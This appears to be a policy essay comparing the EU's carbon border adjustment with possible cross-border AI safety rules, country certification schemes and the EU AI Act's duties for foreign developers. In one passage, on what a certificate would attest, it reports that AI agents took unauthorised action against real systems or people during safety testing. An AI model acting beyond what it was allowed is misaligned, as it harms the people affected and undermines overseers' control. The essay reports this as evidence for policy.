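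The border charge cuts the increase in foreign emissions by 42 percent at this carbon price, though Clausing and colleagues summarise the effect as roughly one third. World emissions fall by only about 5 percent more than they would without the charge, because the carbon price alone accounts for most of the reduction. The EU's and UK's own emissions fall slightly less with the charge, since their plants win back some sales. The charge also raises consumer prices.

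Leakage does not fall to zero, because foreign producers can change where they sell. Low-emission plants send more of their metal to the EU and UK, while high-emission plants sell elsewhere. This lowers the charge importers pay without making any plant cleaner. The EU calls it "resource shuffling" when companies do it to avoid the charge, and the December deal would give the Commission more power to act against it.

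Shuffling is harder when the coalition is larger. The EU and UK account for about a tenth of world consumption of aluminium and steel, so dirty plants have plenty of other customers. Clausing and colleagues also simulated a coalition that includes China, which raises the coalition's share of consumption to 70 percent for aluminium and 60 percent for steel. Emissions then fall by nearly a billion tonnes at a carbon price of 100 dollars, mainly because the carbon price covers most of world production. The border charge adds less to prices, since few buyers remain outside. Proposals for "climate clubs" of states that share a carbon price and penalise outsiders rely on the same reasoning.

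The simulation holds each plant's capacity fixed, because new plants take years to build, so it cannot show companies closing plants in Europe and opening them abroad, the kind of leakage politicians fear most. It also applies the full charge, ignoring the free permits, and counts emissions from the electricity that plants use. Electricity accounts for 531 of the 691 million tonnes of CO2 from aluminium, but the EU does not charge for it on imports of aluminium or steel. The simulation therefore probably overstates the EU scheme's effect on dirty smelters. The UK's charge, planned for 2027, will also be weaker than the simulated one, since *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026) reports a significantly lower cost burden than under the EU's.

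CBAM also depends on emissions data from thousands of foreign factories. In *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*, Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues propose a design that avoids this. A government would set import tariffs and export subsidies just large enough to undo the change in trade that its own carbon price causes. It would need to estimate how strongly domestic output responds to the carbon price and trade responds to tariffs, which it can do without inspecting foreign plants. But clean and dirty foreign factories would face the same tariff, so neither the factories nor their governments would gain by cutting emissions.

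### Do exporting countries respond with carbon prices of their own?

The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon. In the steel example, the exporting country collects 20 euros and the EU collects 130. If that country raised its carbon price to 75 euros, it would collect all 150, including the 130 that would otherwise go to the EU, and its steelmaker would pay no more in total on steel sold to the EU.

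But the country's carbon price must also apply to steel sold at home and in the rest of the world, where nobody refunds it. Clausing and colleagues find that this cost usually outweighs the revenue. Countries outside the coalition gain when the EU and UK tax carbon, because their producers face weaker competition. A border charge reduces that gain from 1.02 billion dollars to 0.87 billion, so staying out becomes less attractive but is still profitable. Lower-income countries that make aluminium, however, would gain up to a billion dollars by joining the EU and UK in taxing it. If China were in the coalition, higher-income countries outside it would lose about 3 billion dollars by adopting a 100-dollar carbon price, but they would cut their emissions by more than 300 million tonnes and come out ahead if they valued each tonne cut at 10 dollars.

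Governments' actions so far are consistent with some influence from CBAM. China extended its emissions trading to industries that CBAM covers, and other countries cited the EU scheme when they considered or adopted carbon prices. Clausing and colleagues report a correlation between discussion of CBAM and the spread of carbon pricing, which does not show that one caused the other. The European Commission counts about 80 carbon pricing schemes in 95 jurisdictions, covering some 28 percent of world emissions in 2025, but it does not separate schemes that respond to CBAM from those that governments wanted anyway. The count also does not show how high the prices are. In the 2023 plant data that Clausing and colleagues use, 92 percent of production faced no carbon tax. ICAP, a partnership of governments interested in emissions trading, notes an expectation that the deduction rules will encourage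 more countries to price carbon. The Commission settled those rules only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will.

### The gap on exports

CBAM equalises carbon costs inside the EU, but it does not help an EU steelmaker that sells elsewhere. Suppose the steelmaker in the example exports a tonne to Brazil after free permits have ended. It has paid 150 euros for its emissions, while a rival from a country with a 10-euro carbon price has paid 20. The steelmaker's costs are 130 euros higher, and no border charge applies to the rival. Free permits currently reduce this disadvantage, because producers can use them for steel sold in Europe or abroad.

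The EU could refund the carbon cost on exports, but then nobody would pay for the emissions from exported steel, and the refund might breach trade law. It has chosen conditional subsidies instead. The Commission proposed a temporary fund for producers that compete in export markets, and in September 2026 the European Parliament backed a version running from 2027 to 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament pushes for stricter carbon rules, new fund to shield exporters*.

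An AI safety rule creates a similar gap. The steelmaker's disadvantage grows with every tonne it exports, but an AI developer pays for its tests once, so its disadvantage abroad comes from the delay they cause, or from a model that refuses more requests than its rivals' models do.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so the EU can add tonnes together, put one price on them and apply that price to every importer. AI risk has no such unit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that researchers have suggested taxing computing power or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Both are measurable, but they track how much AI people use or build, not how risky it is. A token in a recipe would be taxed the same as a token in malware, and a developer that tests its model thoroughly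 would owe as much as one that does not test at all.

A regulator could base the charge on safety test results. It would then need to run or verify the tests on every foreign model, and once it had the results it could simply refuse entry to models that fail. Campolmi and colleagues' approach needs no unit of harm, because the government would set the tariff to offset lost sales instead. But there are no good estimates of how many customers an AI safety rule drives to foreign models, and a tariff that restored the lost sales would still leave the remaining foreign models untested.

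Compliance costs also scale differently for carbon and AI. Carbon costs rise with output, so an importer and an EU producer pay the same for each tonne, however much they sell. Testing an AI model is mostly a fixed cost, and making another copy of the model costs almost nothing. Suppose testing costs 10 million euros and a domestic developer has 20 million subscriptions, so it pays 50 cents for each. A foreign rival has a million subscribers in the same market. If the government charges the rival 50 cents per subscription, it pays 500,000 euros, a twentieth of what the tests would have cost. If the government charges the full 10 million, the rival pays 10 euros per subscription and may leave the market. To put the two on an equal footing, the charge would have to reflect the rival's sales in the rest of the world, which the government may not know.

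A border charge also does not offset the time a foreign developer saves by skipping the tests. If the tests take six weeks, a developer that pays the charge instead can still release its model six weeks earlier than one that runs them. Customers can switch as quickly as they did to DeepSeek's model, so the delay may matter more than the charge.

AI developers can avoid a border charge more easily than steel mills because models are cheap to copy. A mill that diverts dirty steel from Europe has to find other buyers, and the extra supply lowers the price it gets. In the simulation, the carbon price alone raises prices outside the EU and UK by 0.64 percent, but with the border charge they rise by only 0.46 percent. A developer that withdraws from Europe has no surplus stock to sell, because selling a model in one country doesn't reduce how much it can sell in another. But a developer that fixes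 a dangerous flaw to satisfy one regulator can also fix it in every other copy at little extra cost, whereas a mill that sells clean steel to Europe doesn't make its other steel any cleaner.

Border officials can find a shipment of steel because it arrives at a port with a product code, a weight and a registered importer who answers for it. A model on a foreign server arrives as ordinary internet traffic, and a downloaded file of weights does not go through customs. The EU already has trouble with small parcels bought online. Under the December deal, foreign sellers would have to surrender certificates for all such "distance sales" from July 2028, whatever their value, so that they cannot split a large delivery into many small ones. In 2025, by contrast, the Commission had proposed a threshold to exempt most small importers, as a Council of the EU paper describes. Making the seller responsible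 could work for a paid AI service, because the seller has an account for each customer and receives their payments. It does not work for a free download, where there may be no sale to charge.

Finally, a price suits a harm that builds up gradually. Each extra tonne of CO2 adds a little to the damage, so it makes sense to let a company emit it if doing so is worth more to the company than the price. A single release of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon might do enormous damage, and no fee the developer could pay would make that acceptable. A state that knows a model has this ability should keep it off the market. Faivre and Cen think that violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may also be poor candidates for taxation, and they present AI taxes as a complement to other rules.

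### Taxing AI where people use it

The carbon scheme is useful to AI policy mainly as a lesson in where to apply a rule. The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) applies where a company produces, so the company can avoid it by moving production abroad. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) applies where the buyer is, so a foreign producer can avoid it only by giving up EU buyers.

Several American states now face the same choice with data centres. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax directly on data centres' electricity use. They warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to seek out the jurisdictions with the lowest rates, or to move their computing abroad. If a company spends 100 a year running a model in a state that adds a tax of 6, and could run it elsewhere for 103, it saves 3 by moving. Its customers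 still get the same answers from the same model, and the state collects no tax on that computing.

Whether moving the data centre defeats the tax depends on the tax's purpose. If the state wanted to spare its residents higher power bills and strained water supplies, the move achieves that, though another community may face the same problems. But the move completely defeats a tax meant to reduce harm from the model itself or to raise money for people who lose their jobs to AI.

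Faivre and Cen also consider consumption taxes on AI services. If the state levied the 6 on services sold to its residents, the company would owe it wherever its computers were, so moving them would save nothing. Such a tax should therefore leak less than one on data centres, but some leakage would remain, because a business could buy AI services through a foreign branch and an individual could hide their location. Tax officials would also have to decide what counts as AI, which Faivre and Cen consider hard throughout the supply chain. They ask whether the electricity behind a search engine's results is related to AI if the results later help train a model. A consumption tax would raise the same question about a search engine that writes some of its own answers.

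A consumption tax also avoids the export gap, because a domestic developer owes nothing on sales to foreigners. A duty to test cannot work this way, because the developer has already paid for the tests by the time it exports the model. The state could narrow the gap by paying for the tests with a tax on all AI services sold in its market, including foreign ones. Domestic developers would then be relieved of the cost of testing, but they would still lose time. Faivre and Cen argue that tax revenue could fund oversight of AI, though they do not propose this arrangement.

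### Crediting what a developer has already done

The most promising part of CBAM for AI is the deduction for carbon prices paid abroad. A market-access condition could similarly accept tests that a developer has already passed under another country's rules. Developers would then not have to pay for the same test twice, and the condition would look less like protection for local companies.

The EU's conditions for the deduction suggest what an AI regulator should check. The EU credits only what a producer has paid, so an AI regulator should credit only tests that the developer has completed on the version it wants to sell. The EU also requires an independent certifier, because both the producer and its government gain from overstating the payment. Finally, it requires the foreign scheme to cover goods sold at home. Without a similar rule, a government could require strict tests for the models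 its companies export to the regulator's market and none for those they sell elsewhere.

Default values could also carry over. An importer that cannot show where a precursor came from pays the highest rate, so it has a reason to ask its suppliers. Similarly, if a company that sells a writing assistant cannot name the model behind it or produce that model's test results, the regulator could treat the model as untested. The company would then have to get the information from the developer, and the regulator would not have to trace the supply chain itself.

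Credits for AI tests would be harder to calculate than credits for carbon. A producer that has paid 10 euros of a 75-euro carbon price owes the other 65, but AI tests measure different things, such as cyberattack skills and help with biological weapons, so regulators would have to compare them one by one and require the missing ones. A foreign government would also gain less from setting up its own AI tests than from charging for carbon. Under CBAM it can collect revenue that would otherwise go to the EU, whereas it has to pay people to run AI tests. In return, its companies can enter another market without repeating the tests, which matters most to governments whose developers sell a great deal there.

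## How would certifying whole countries work?

A regulator that accepts foreign tests has to compare them one model at a time. It could instead examine the foreign government once and then admit every developer under that government's supervision to its market. Trager and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. They thought states could later extend the plan to other systems.

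### The International AI Organization

The organization's minimum standards would cover threats to public safety, where governments have the most in common, and each country would set its own rules on matters such as privacy. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show the auditors that its regulators can reliably enforce them.

The organization's members would impose any penalties, through import bans and, if they chose, export limits, since the organization itself could not punish anyone. How much this would hurt an outsider depends on the members' share of the world market.

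In its strict form, the import ban covers any AI product whose supply chain includes an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues also describe a looser form, which requires only that any AI behind a product was trained in a certified country. The difference matters to countries that use AI without building it. Under the looser form, a Kenyan software company that builds on an American model can export as long as the United States has a certificate, while under the strict form Kenya needs one too.

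The report sketches a system of licences as an example of what the standards might require. A developer would need a licence for any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations. It would have to describe the data, training method and hardware to its regulator in advance, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The company would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need one too, and it could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. This ban would make it harder to escape rules on training by renting computers abroad, because no data centre in a certified country could accept the job.

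Members might still fail to enforce the bans. Shutting out a trading partner's goods costs a country's own importers money, while all the members share the benefit, so each government would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept importing from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, and its exporters would lose access to the other members' markets. A government that disliked enforcing the bans would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

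Certifying whole countries would be harder to launch, because every founder would have to commit to trade bans. The system could also collapse if a very large market left, because the remaining members would have to ban its goods or drop the condition, and some might prefer to drop it.

Some evidence suggests that trade penalties help treaties work. Trager and colleagues cite 2022 research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. But governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, in which case the penalties would explain less of the difference.

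### Why countries rather than companies

An international inspectorate could examine AI developers directly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. The main argument against this is that it could expose secrets. Judging whether an advanced model is safe can require access to its algorithms, training data and internal workings. Foreign inspectors could pass on what they learn, and hackers could steal the inspectorate's files. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some states used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets. Under their plan, the developer's own government would examine the sensitive details, and international auditors would review how that government oversees developers.

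A national regulator can also act faster than the IAEA. The IAEA refers violations to the United Nations Security Council, where disagreements between the major powers can delay a response. Certifying countries also weakens a government's incentive to relax its rules, because doing so to attract one developer puts the market access of every AI exporter in the country at risk.

The arrangement is weakest for the most capable models, where the risk is greatest, because the countries with the leading developers would inspect their own companies. To explain why outside monitoring is credible, Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's work to an elevator inspection and said that a sign from the owner vouching for the elevator might be less convincing. Smaller countries could ask the international organization to monitor their companies, which would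 be cheaper than building an expert agency.

### Military and intelligence systems

The plan leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as warfare or intelligence. Trager and colleagues give three reasons. First, private companies were leading the field. In 2022 American companies invested about 47 billion dollars in AI, compared with about 3 billion from the US government. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules, so adding international ones looked feasible, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Third, they expected civilian rules to improve military systems indirectly, because armed forces rely on civilian technology.

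But whether a project counts as civilian depends on who directs it, so a government could use the exemption to keep a model from auditors by bringing its development under an intelligence agency. A stricter certificate would have little existing law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that defence exemptions recur across the jurisdictions it covers, including the EU.

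### Starting with a few states

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the organization's structure within six months. The detailed standards could follow. Governments have moved this fast before. In 1944, 52 of them negotiated the convention behind today's civil aviation system in about a month.

A smaller group of states could begin in parallel and admit others over time. Like-minded governments would share information more readily and agree sooner. Their progress would also give hesitant states a reason to negotiate, because those states might otherwise have to meet standards they had no part in writing. But outsiders may see such standards as illegitimate. To keep both sides involved, the founders could reserve some board seats for the most advanced AI countries and others for countries without leading developers. The IAEA similarly reserves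 board seats for ten countries advanced in nuclear technology.

In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development, but auditing one another's regulators would be much more intrusive.

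### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The plan borrows from three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation, including their legislation, their licensing and whether they resolve known safety problems, and publishes the results. Individual states impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of whether a country's oversight meets ICAO standards, and can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States if it does not. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

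States can also impose narrower bans. In 2015, after a charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped flights to and from that one airport. Countries that fall short can get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to provide training.

As evidence of success, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over those 75 years, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from auditing governments.

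The International Maritime Organization (IMO) also audits states and has no enforcement powers, but other countries' ports can refuse or detain ships from a country that falls short of key standards. Ships from member states also risk costly inspections and delays if they call at that country's ports, so the penalty affects trade in both directions. A port can inspect a ship whether or not the country whose flag it flies has joined the system, which gives the importing state a backstop if a foreign government's assurances turn out to be worthless. The equivalent for AI would be to test the foreign model itself, which takes scarce expertise and the developer's cooperation.

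The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up to fight money laundering, comes closest to what an AI certificate would require. Its evaluators check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and separately judge whether the authorities achieve 11 outcomes in practice. FATF places countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list to warn banks and governments elsewhere.

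The share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, according to Trager and colleagues, who acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. The FATF's record is therefore good evidence that outside evaluation and public lists can accompany rapid changes in national rules, but weak evidence that those changes reduce money laundering. An AI organization could easily end up in the same position, with a growing number of certified countries and no measure of whether their models had become safer.

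### Certifying models or developers instead

A state could examine each model instead of assessing the foreign government. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how "approval regulation", based on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs, might do this. A developer planning a very large training run would first need the regulator's authorisation. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The developer would run the experiments after training. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how it could be released and what safeguards the developer must maintain.

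Certifying a developer falls between the two. An examiner would look at the company's security, staff and procedures rather than at a particular model. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) reviewed existing schemes and proposals and found some that certify AI systems, individuals or organisations, but none that certify how development processes are managed.

| | Certify the model | Certify the developer | Certify the country |
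|---|---|---|---|
| Main object of the check | Test results | Security and procedures | Laws and enforcement |
| Careful developer in a lax country | Can enter | Can enter | Cannot enter |
| Careless developer in a certified country | Must pass tests itself | Must pass an audit itself | Can enter until its own regulator acts |
| Who sees the developer's secrets | The importing state's examiners | The importing state's examiners | Its own regulator |
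| When a new check is needed | With each major model | At intervals | At intervals |

The options in the table can overlap. The FAA approves aircraft designs and also evaluates other countries' aviation regulators. Certifying countries for AI would also depend on national regulators that check individual models or developers, because otherwise the auditors would have little enforcement to assess.

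Under mutual recognition, two states agree to accept each other's test certificates. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that could use such agreements, in which companies do not know which standards to follow or which firms to hire to check their compliance. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs certification systems for electrical goods, goes further by having its testing bodies review one another's work and barring countries in the system from repeating a test that another has done. Trager and colleagues explain that this prevents governments from making the process more onerous or political.

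The number of agreements between pairs of states grows quickly with the number of states. Ten states would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, but only ten audits by a single international organization. An audit can be much looser than mutual recognition, though, because two regulators can both meet a minimum standard while running quite different tests.

### What a certificate would have to attest

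A certificate would show an importer that the exporting country's laws require developers to control serious risks, and that its regulators can detect and stop a developer that does not. It would not directly certify any model. Its value would still depend on how well those regulators can judge models, because a diligent regulator with poor tests will approve dangerous ones.

Some parts of a country's AI oversight are relatively easy to check. Auditors can read its laws, count its regulator's staff and look up whether the regulator has ever penalised anyone. The regulator can check whether a developer ran the required tests and how it protects its models from theft. Judging from the test results whether a model is safe is much harder. If a model carries out a cyberattack in a test, the testers know that it can. If it fails, it may still be capable of one, because the testers may have given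 it the wrong tools or instructions, or too little time.

In 2023 Trager and colleagues called model evaluation an emerging field and noted that models sometimes acquire abilities that surprise their creators. A year later *Certified Safe* identified two unsolved problems: drawing up a complete and specific list of requirements for release, and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets each of them.

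Testers have gained experience since then. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report drew on evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems, according to the World Internet Conference. But the tests have shown how hard the models are to contain. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during testing. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. A certificate would therefore have to cover how a regulator runs its tests as well as what it tests for.

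Cihon and colleagues suggest designing certificates around governance requirements that will stay useful, such as training for developers, and revising the technical requirements as AI changes. A country certificate could likewise require a regulator with legal powers, access to models before release and enough qualified staff, while the organization kept updating the list of tests. This would limit the certificate to what auditors can attest today, but it would give weaker assurance than an aircraft certificate.

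### Lenient audits and sheltered companies

Auditors may be lenient with powerful members, or a country may pass the right laws but not apply them. Cihon and colleagues warn that certification often fails because the certified practice is only symbolic. Publishing the audits would make leniency harder to hide. Trager and colleagues also recommend a permanent staff independent of the member states and a board that includes civil society and technical experts.

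States could also check one another's regulators themselves, as the FAA does alongside ICAO. This would protect them from a captured auditor, but it would bring back much of the duplication that a common certificate should remove, and a government could fail a rival's regulator for political reasons. The International Electrotechnical Commission's ban on repeat testing avoids this danger but requires states to trust one another more, which is easier for electrical goods than for AI models with possible military uses.

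A certified country might also protect one favoured company that breaks the rules. Suppose it has ten AI exporters with equal sales, and one skips its safety tests. Withdrawing the country's certificate would cut off all ten, so companies that complied would account for nine-tenths of the lost sales. The organization might hesitate to withdraw it, and the government might count on that.

The nine other exporters would have a strong motive to press their government to act, and country certification relies on that pressure. The organization could also issue warnings before withdrawing a certificate, as the FATF does with its grey list. Members could ban only the offending company's products, as Britain banned flights to a single airport. Another option is to require international monitoring of individual companies as a condition of access. Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial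 because it would apply a state's rules to companies outside its territory, and they warn that it would make the certificate of the companies' home country less valuable.

### Poorer countries and missing standards

A poor country may have no regulator able to license AI developers, even if its companies behave well. International monitoring would lower the cost, and the organization doing it could also train officials, as ICAO and the IMO do. Under the looser import rule, a country that only builds applications on models from certified countries might not need a certificate at all. But the obligations would fall on governments that had little say in writing them. For example, Schwab and colleagues count 11 states from outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate its AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI. None of them was in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

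There are also no agreed minimum standards to certify against. Trager and colleagues accept this and make their plan conditional on enough international consensus. Governments do not agree on which models need special scrutiny. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations, while California's law on advanced models starts at 10²⁶. The 2023 plan suggested a threshold of 10²⁴, so a country that copied California's could leave out models that used up to 100 times as much computation as the plan's limit.

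Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, partly because better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same ability. They doubt that an international body could keep its standards up to date, and see persuading states to join as the other main difficulty. The trade bans in the certification plan are meant to persuade states to join, but they don't help keep the standards up to date.

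Countries have made more progress in working together on testing than in agreeing what AI models must pass. An international network of government testing bodies has run joint tests and in February 2026 published areas of consensus on how to conduct automated evaluations. Common methods would make it easier for countries to recognise each other's results, but countries could still disagree about which results are acceptable and which are dangerous.

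### How many countries could qualify?

Few countries have the laws that a certificate would require. Schwab and colleagues examined legislation, official guidance and strategies in 20 jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI that covered assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions with monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. How many jurisdictions might qualify depends heavily on how strict the certifying body's requirements are.

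| Possible requirement, as of July 2026 | Jurisdictions that meet it |
|---|---|
| Some provision in at least three of the four areas | 16 |
| Some provision in all four areas | 11 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 |
| Binding, economy-wide duty on developers to assess risks | The EU and South Korea |
| Binding duty on developers concerning model evaluation | The EU only |

Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya, for example, have provisions in all four areas but no binding ones. Most bodies that evaluate AI have no power to act on their findings, so auditors who asked about enforcement would fail countries whose testing is technically excellent. The EU leads partly because Schwab and colleagues based some of their categories on its AI Act. They recorded what the texts require, and practice may be better or worse.

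The World Internet Conference, which brings together officials, companies and researchers, assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. Most were relatively strong on institutions and weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. At most seven countries (fewer than 30 percent) had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy AI or for reporting incidents. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the assessment, also helped write the 2023 certification plan.

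The count of 20 leaves out the United States and China, which supply most of the leading models. In late 2025, Faveri and colleagues found no US federal law that applied to systems such as large language models. If a certificate had required binding national rules then, American models could not have entered members' markets. Founding members without comparable models of their own would have had to either give up some of the best models available or lower the standard enough for the United States to pass.

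The plan could still work if few countries qualified at first, since compliance with the FATF's recommendations more than doubled in ten years. Bills that would place mandatory duties on AI providers were pending in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria in July 2026, and the prospect of a certificate might help them pass. But these countries export little AI, so an import ban gives their legislators little reason to hurry. Restrictions on the chips and models they buy from abroad would matter much more.

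## What do existing laws require of foreign AI developers?

The European Union's AI Act already sets conditions for foreign AI models. It deals with each developer separately, so a developer's access to the EU market does not depend on how strictly its home country regulates AI. China, California and New York also have laws that apply to foreign developers, but they require less than the AI Act does, or something different.

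### Whom the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, for payment or free of charge. A company in Toronto with no staff in Europe is therefore covered by the Act once it sells API access to a customer in Lyon.

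The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on one model.

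The Act also applies when a system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a bank in Madrid sends loan applications to a contractor in Singapore, which scores them with AI and returns the scores. The Act covers the contractor because the bank uses the scores in the EU, even though the contractor has sold no software there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points to Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory text, which gives the prevention of circumvention as a reason for this rule. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, whereas Article 2 requires only that the output be used there. A contractor that did not know where its scores would be used could try to exploit the difference.

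The output rule applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, but not to the models inside them. If a foreign developer's customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat the developer as the provider of a model on the EU market. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where others may distribute and use its model, the customer takes on the provider's duties instead, including documenting a training process that it did not observe.

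Under the EU AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The regulator therefore has a contact in the EU, but any fine for breaking the model rules falls on the provider, whose assets may be outside the EU.

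### Product and process duties

The Act places one set of duties on providers of all general-purpose models and a further set on providers of models with systemic risk. Separate transparency duties apply to chatbots and other systems that interact with the public or generate content.

| Duty | Who owes it | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | Providers of chatbots and content generators | Product |
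| Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | All general-purpose model providers | Product |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All general-purpose model providers | Product |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All general-purpose model providers | Process |
| Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | Providers of systemic-risk models | Product, though the results hold for every copy |
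| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers of systemic-risk models | Mixed |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of systemic-risk models | Process |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack | Providers of systemic-risk models | Process |

Legally, a developer that trains one model for the EU market and another for everyone else owes these duties only for the first. In practice, few developers would train separate models because of the costs that Siegmann and Anderljung describe.

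The duty to reduce systemic risks is harder to classify, because the Act refers to risks "at Union level". If a developer filtered cyberattack requests only for European users, a criminal in another country could still use the unfiltered version to attack a hospital in Europe, so the risk at Union level would remain. On this reading, the duty is a process condition, because the developer can protect Europeans only by restricting the model worldwide. No court has yet ruled on this question.

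Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes its measures. A signatory writes a framework stating which risks it will accept, confirms it at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If the risks are unacceptable, it must hold the model back or withdraw it until it has reduced them. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model.

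Companies outside the EU can enter the market without following the Code if they comply with the Act in another way, so Kyrychenko and colleagues are mistaken in writing that they must follow it. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the detailed commitment to use outside testers comes from the Code. A foreign developer that has not signed the Code therefore has more room to argue that its own staff can do the testing. However, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

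### The powers behind the duties

The AI Office usually starts with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice, with formal powers available when they are not enough. The formal steps become steadily more severe:

1. The Office requests documents and information from the provider.
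2. It evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so, for instance when the information is insufficient. The provider must give them access.
3. It requests that the provider comply with its duties or reduce a risk that the evaluation has revealed.
4. It requests that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. The Commission fines the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

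The Commission can impose a fine without going through every step. A provider that ignores a request for information, or gives a misleading answer, already risks the full 3 percent, as Mondaq explains. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how providers must give evaluators access to their models and how they can defend themselves in proceedings that may end in a fine.

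The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of more than 500 million euros, and 15 million euros for a smaller one. A start-up with a turnover of 50 million could therefore in theory lose 30 percent of it, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Large developers have less to fear, because 3 percent is half the limit in the draft Act, which was already too low to make the developer in the earlier illustration comply. For a large company, the fourth step matters most, because it turns the Act from a set of domestic rules with fines into a condition of market access.

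The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and applications from the same provider as the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities therefore supervise an American company that sells a writing assistant built on another company's model, while the AI Office supervises the model's developer. The Commission adds that this will work only if member states designate those authorities and give them enough resources.

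### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

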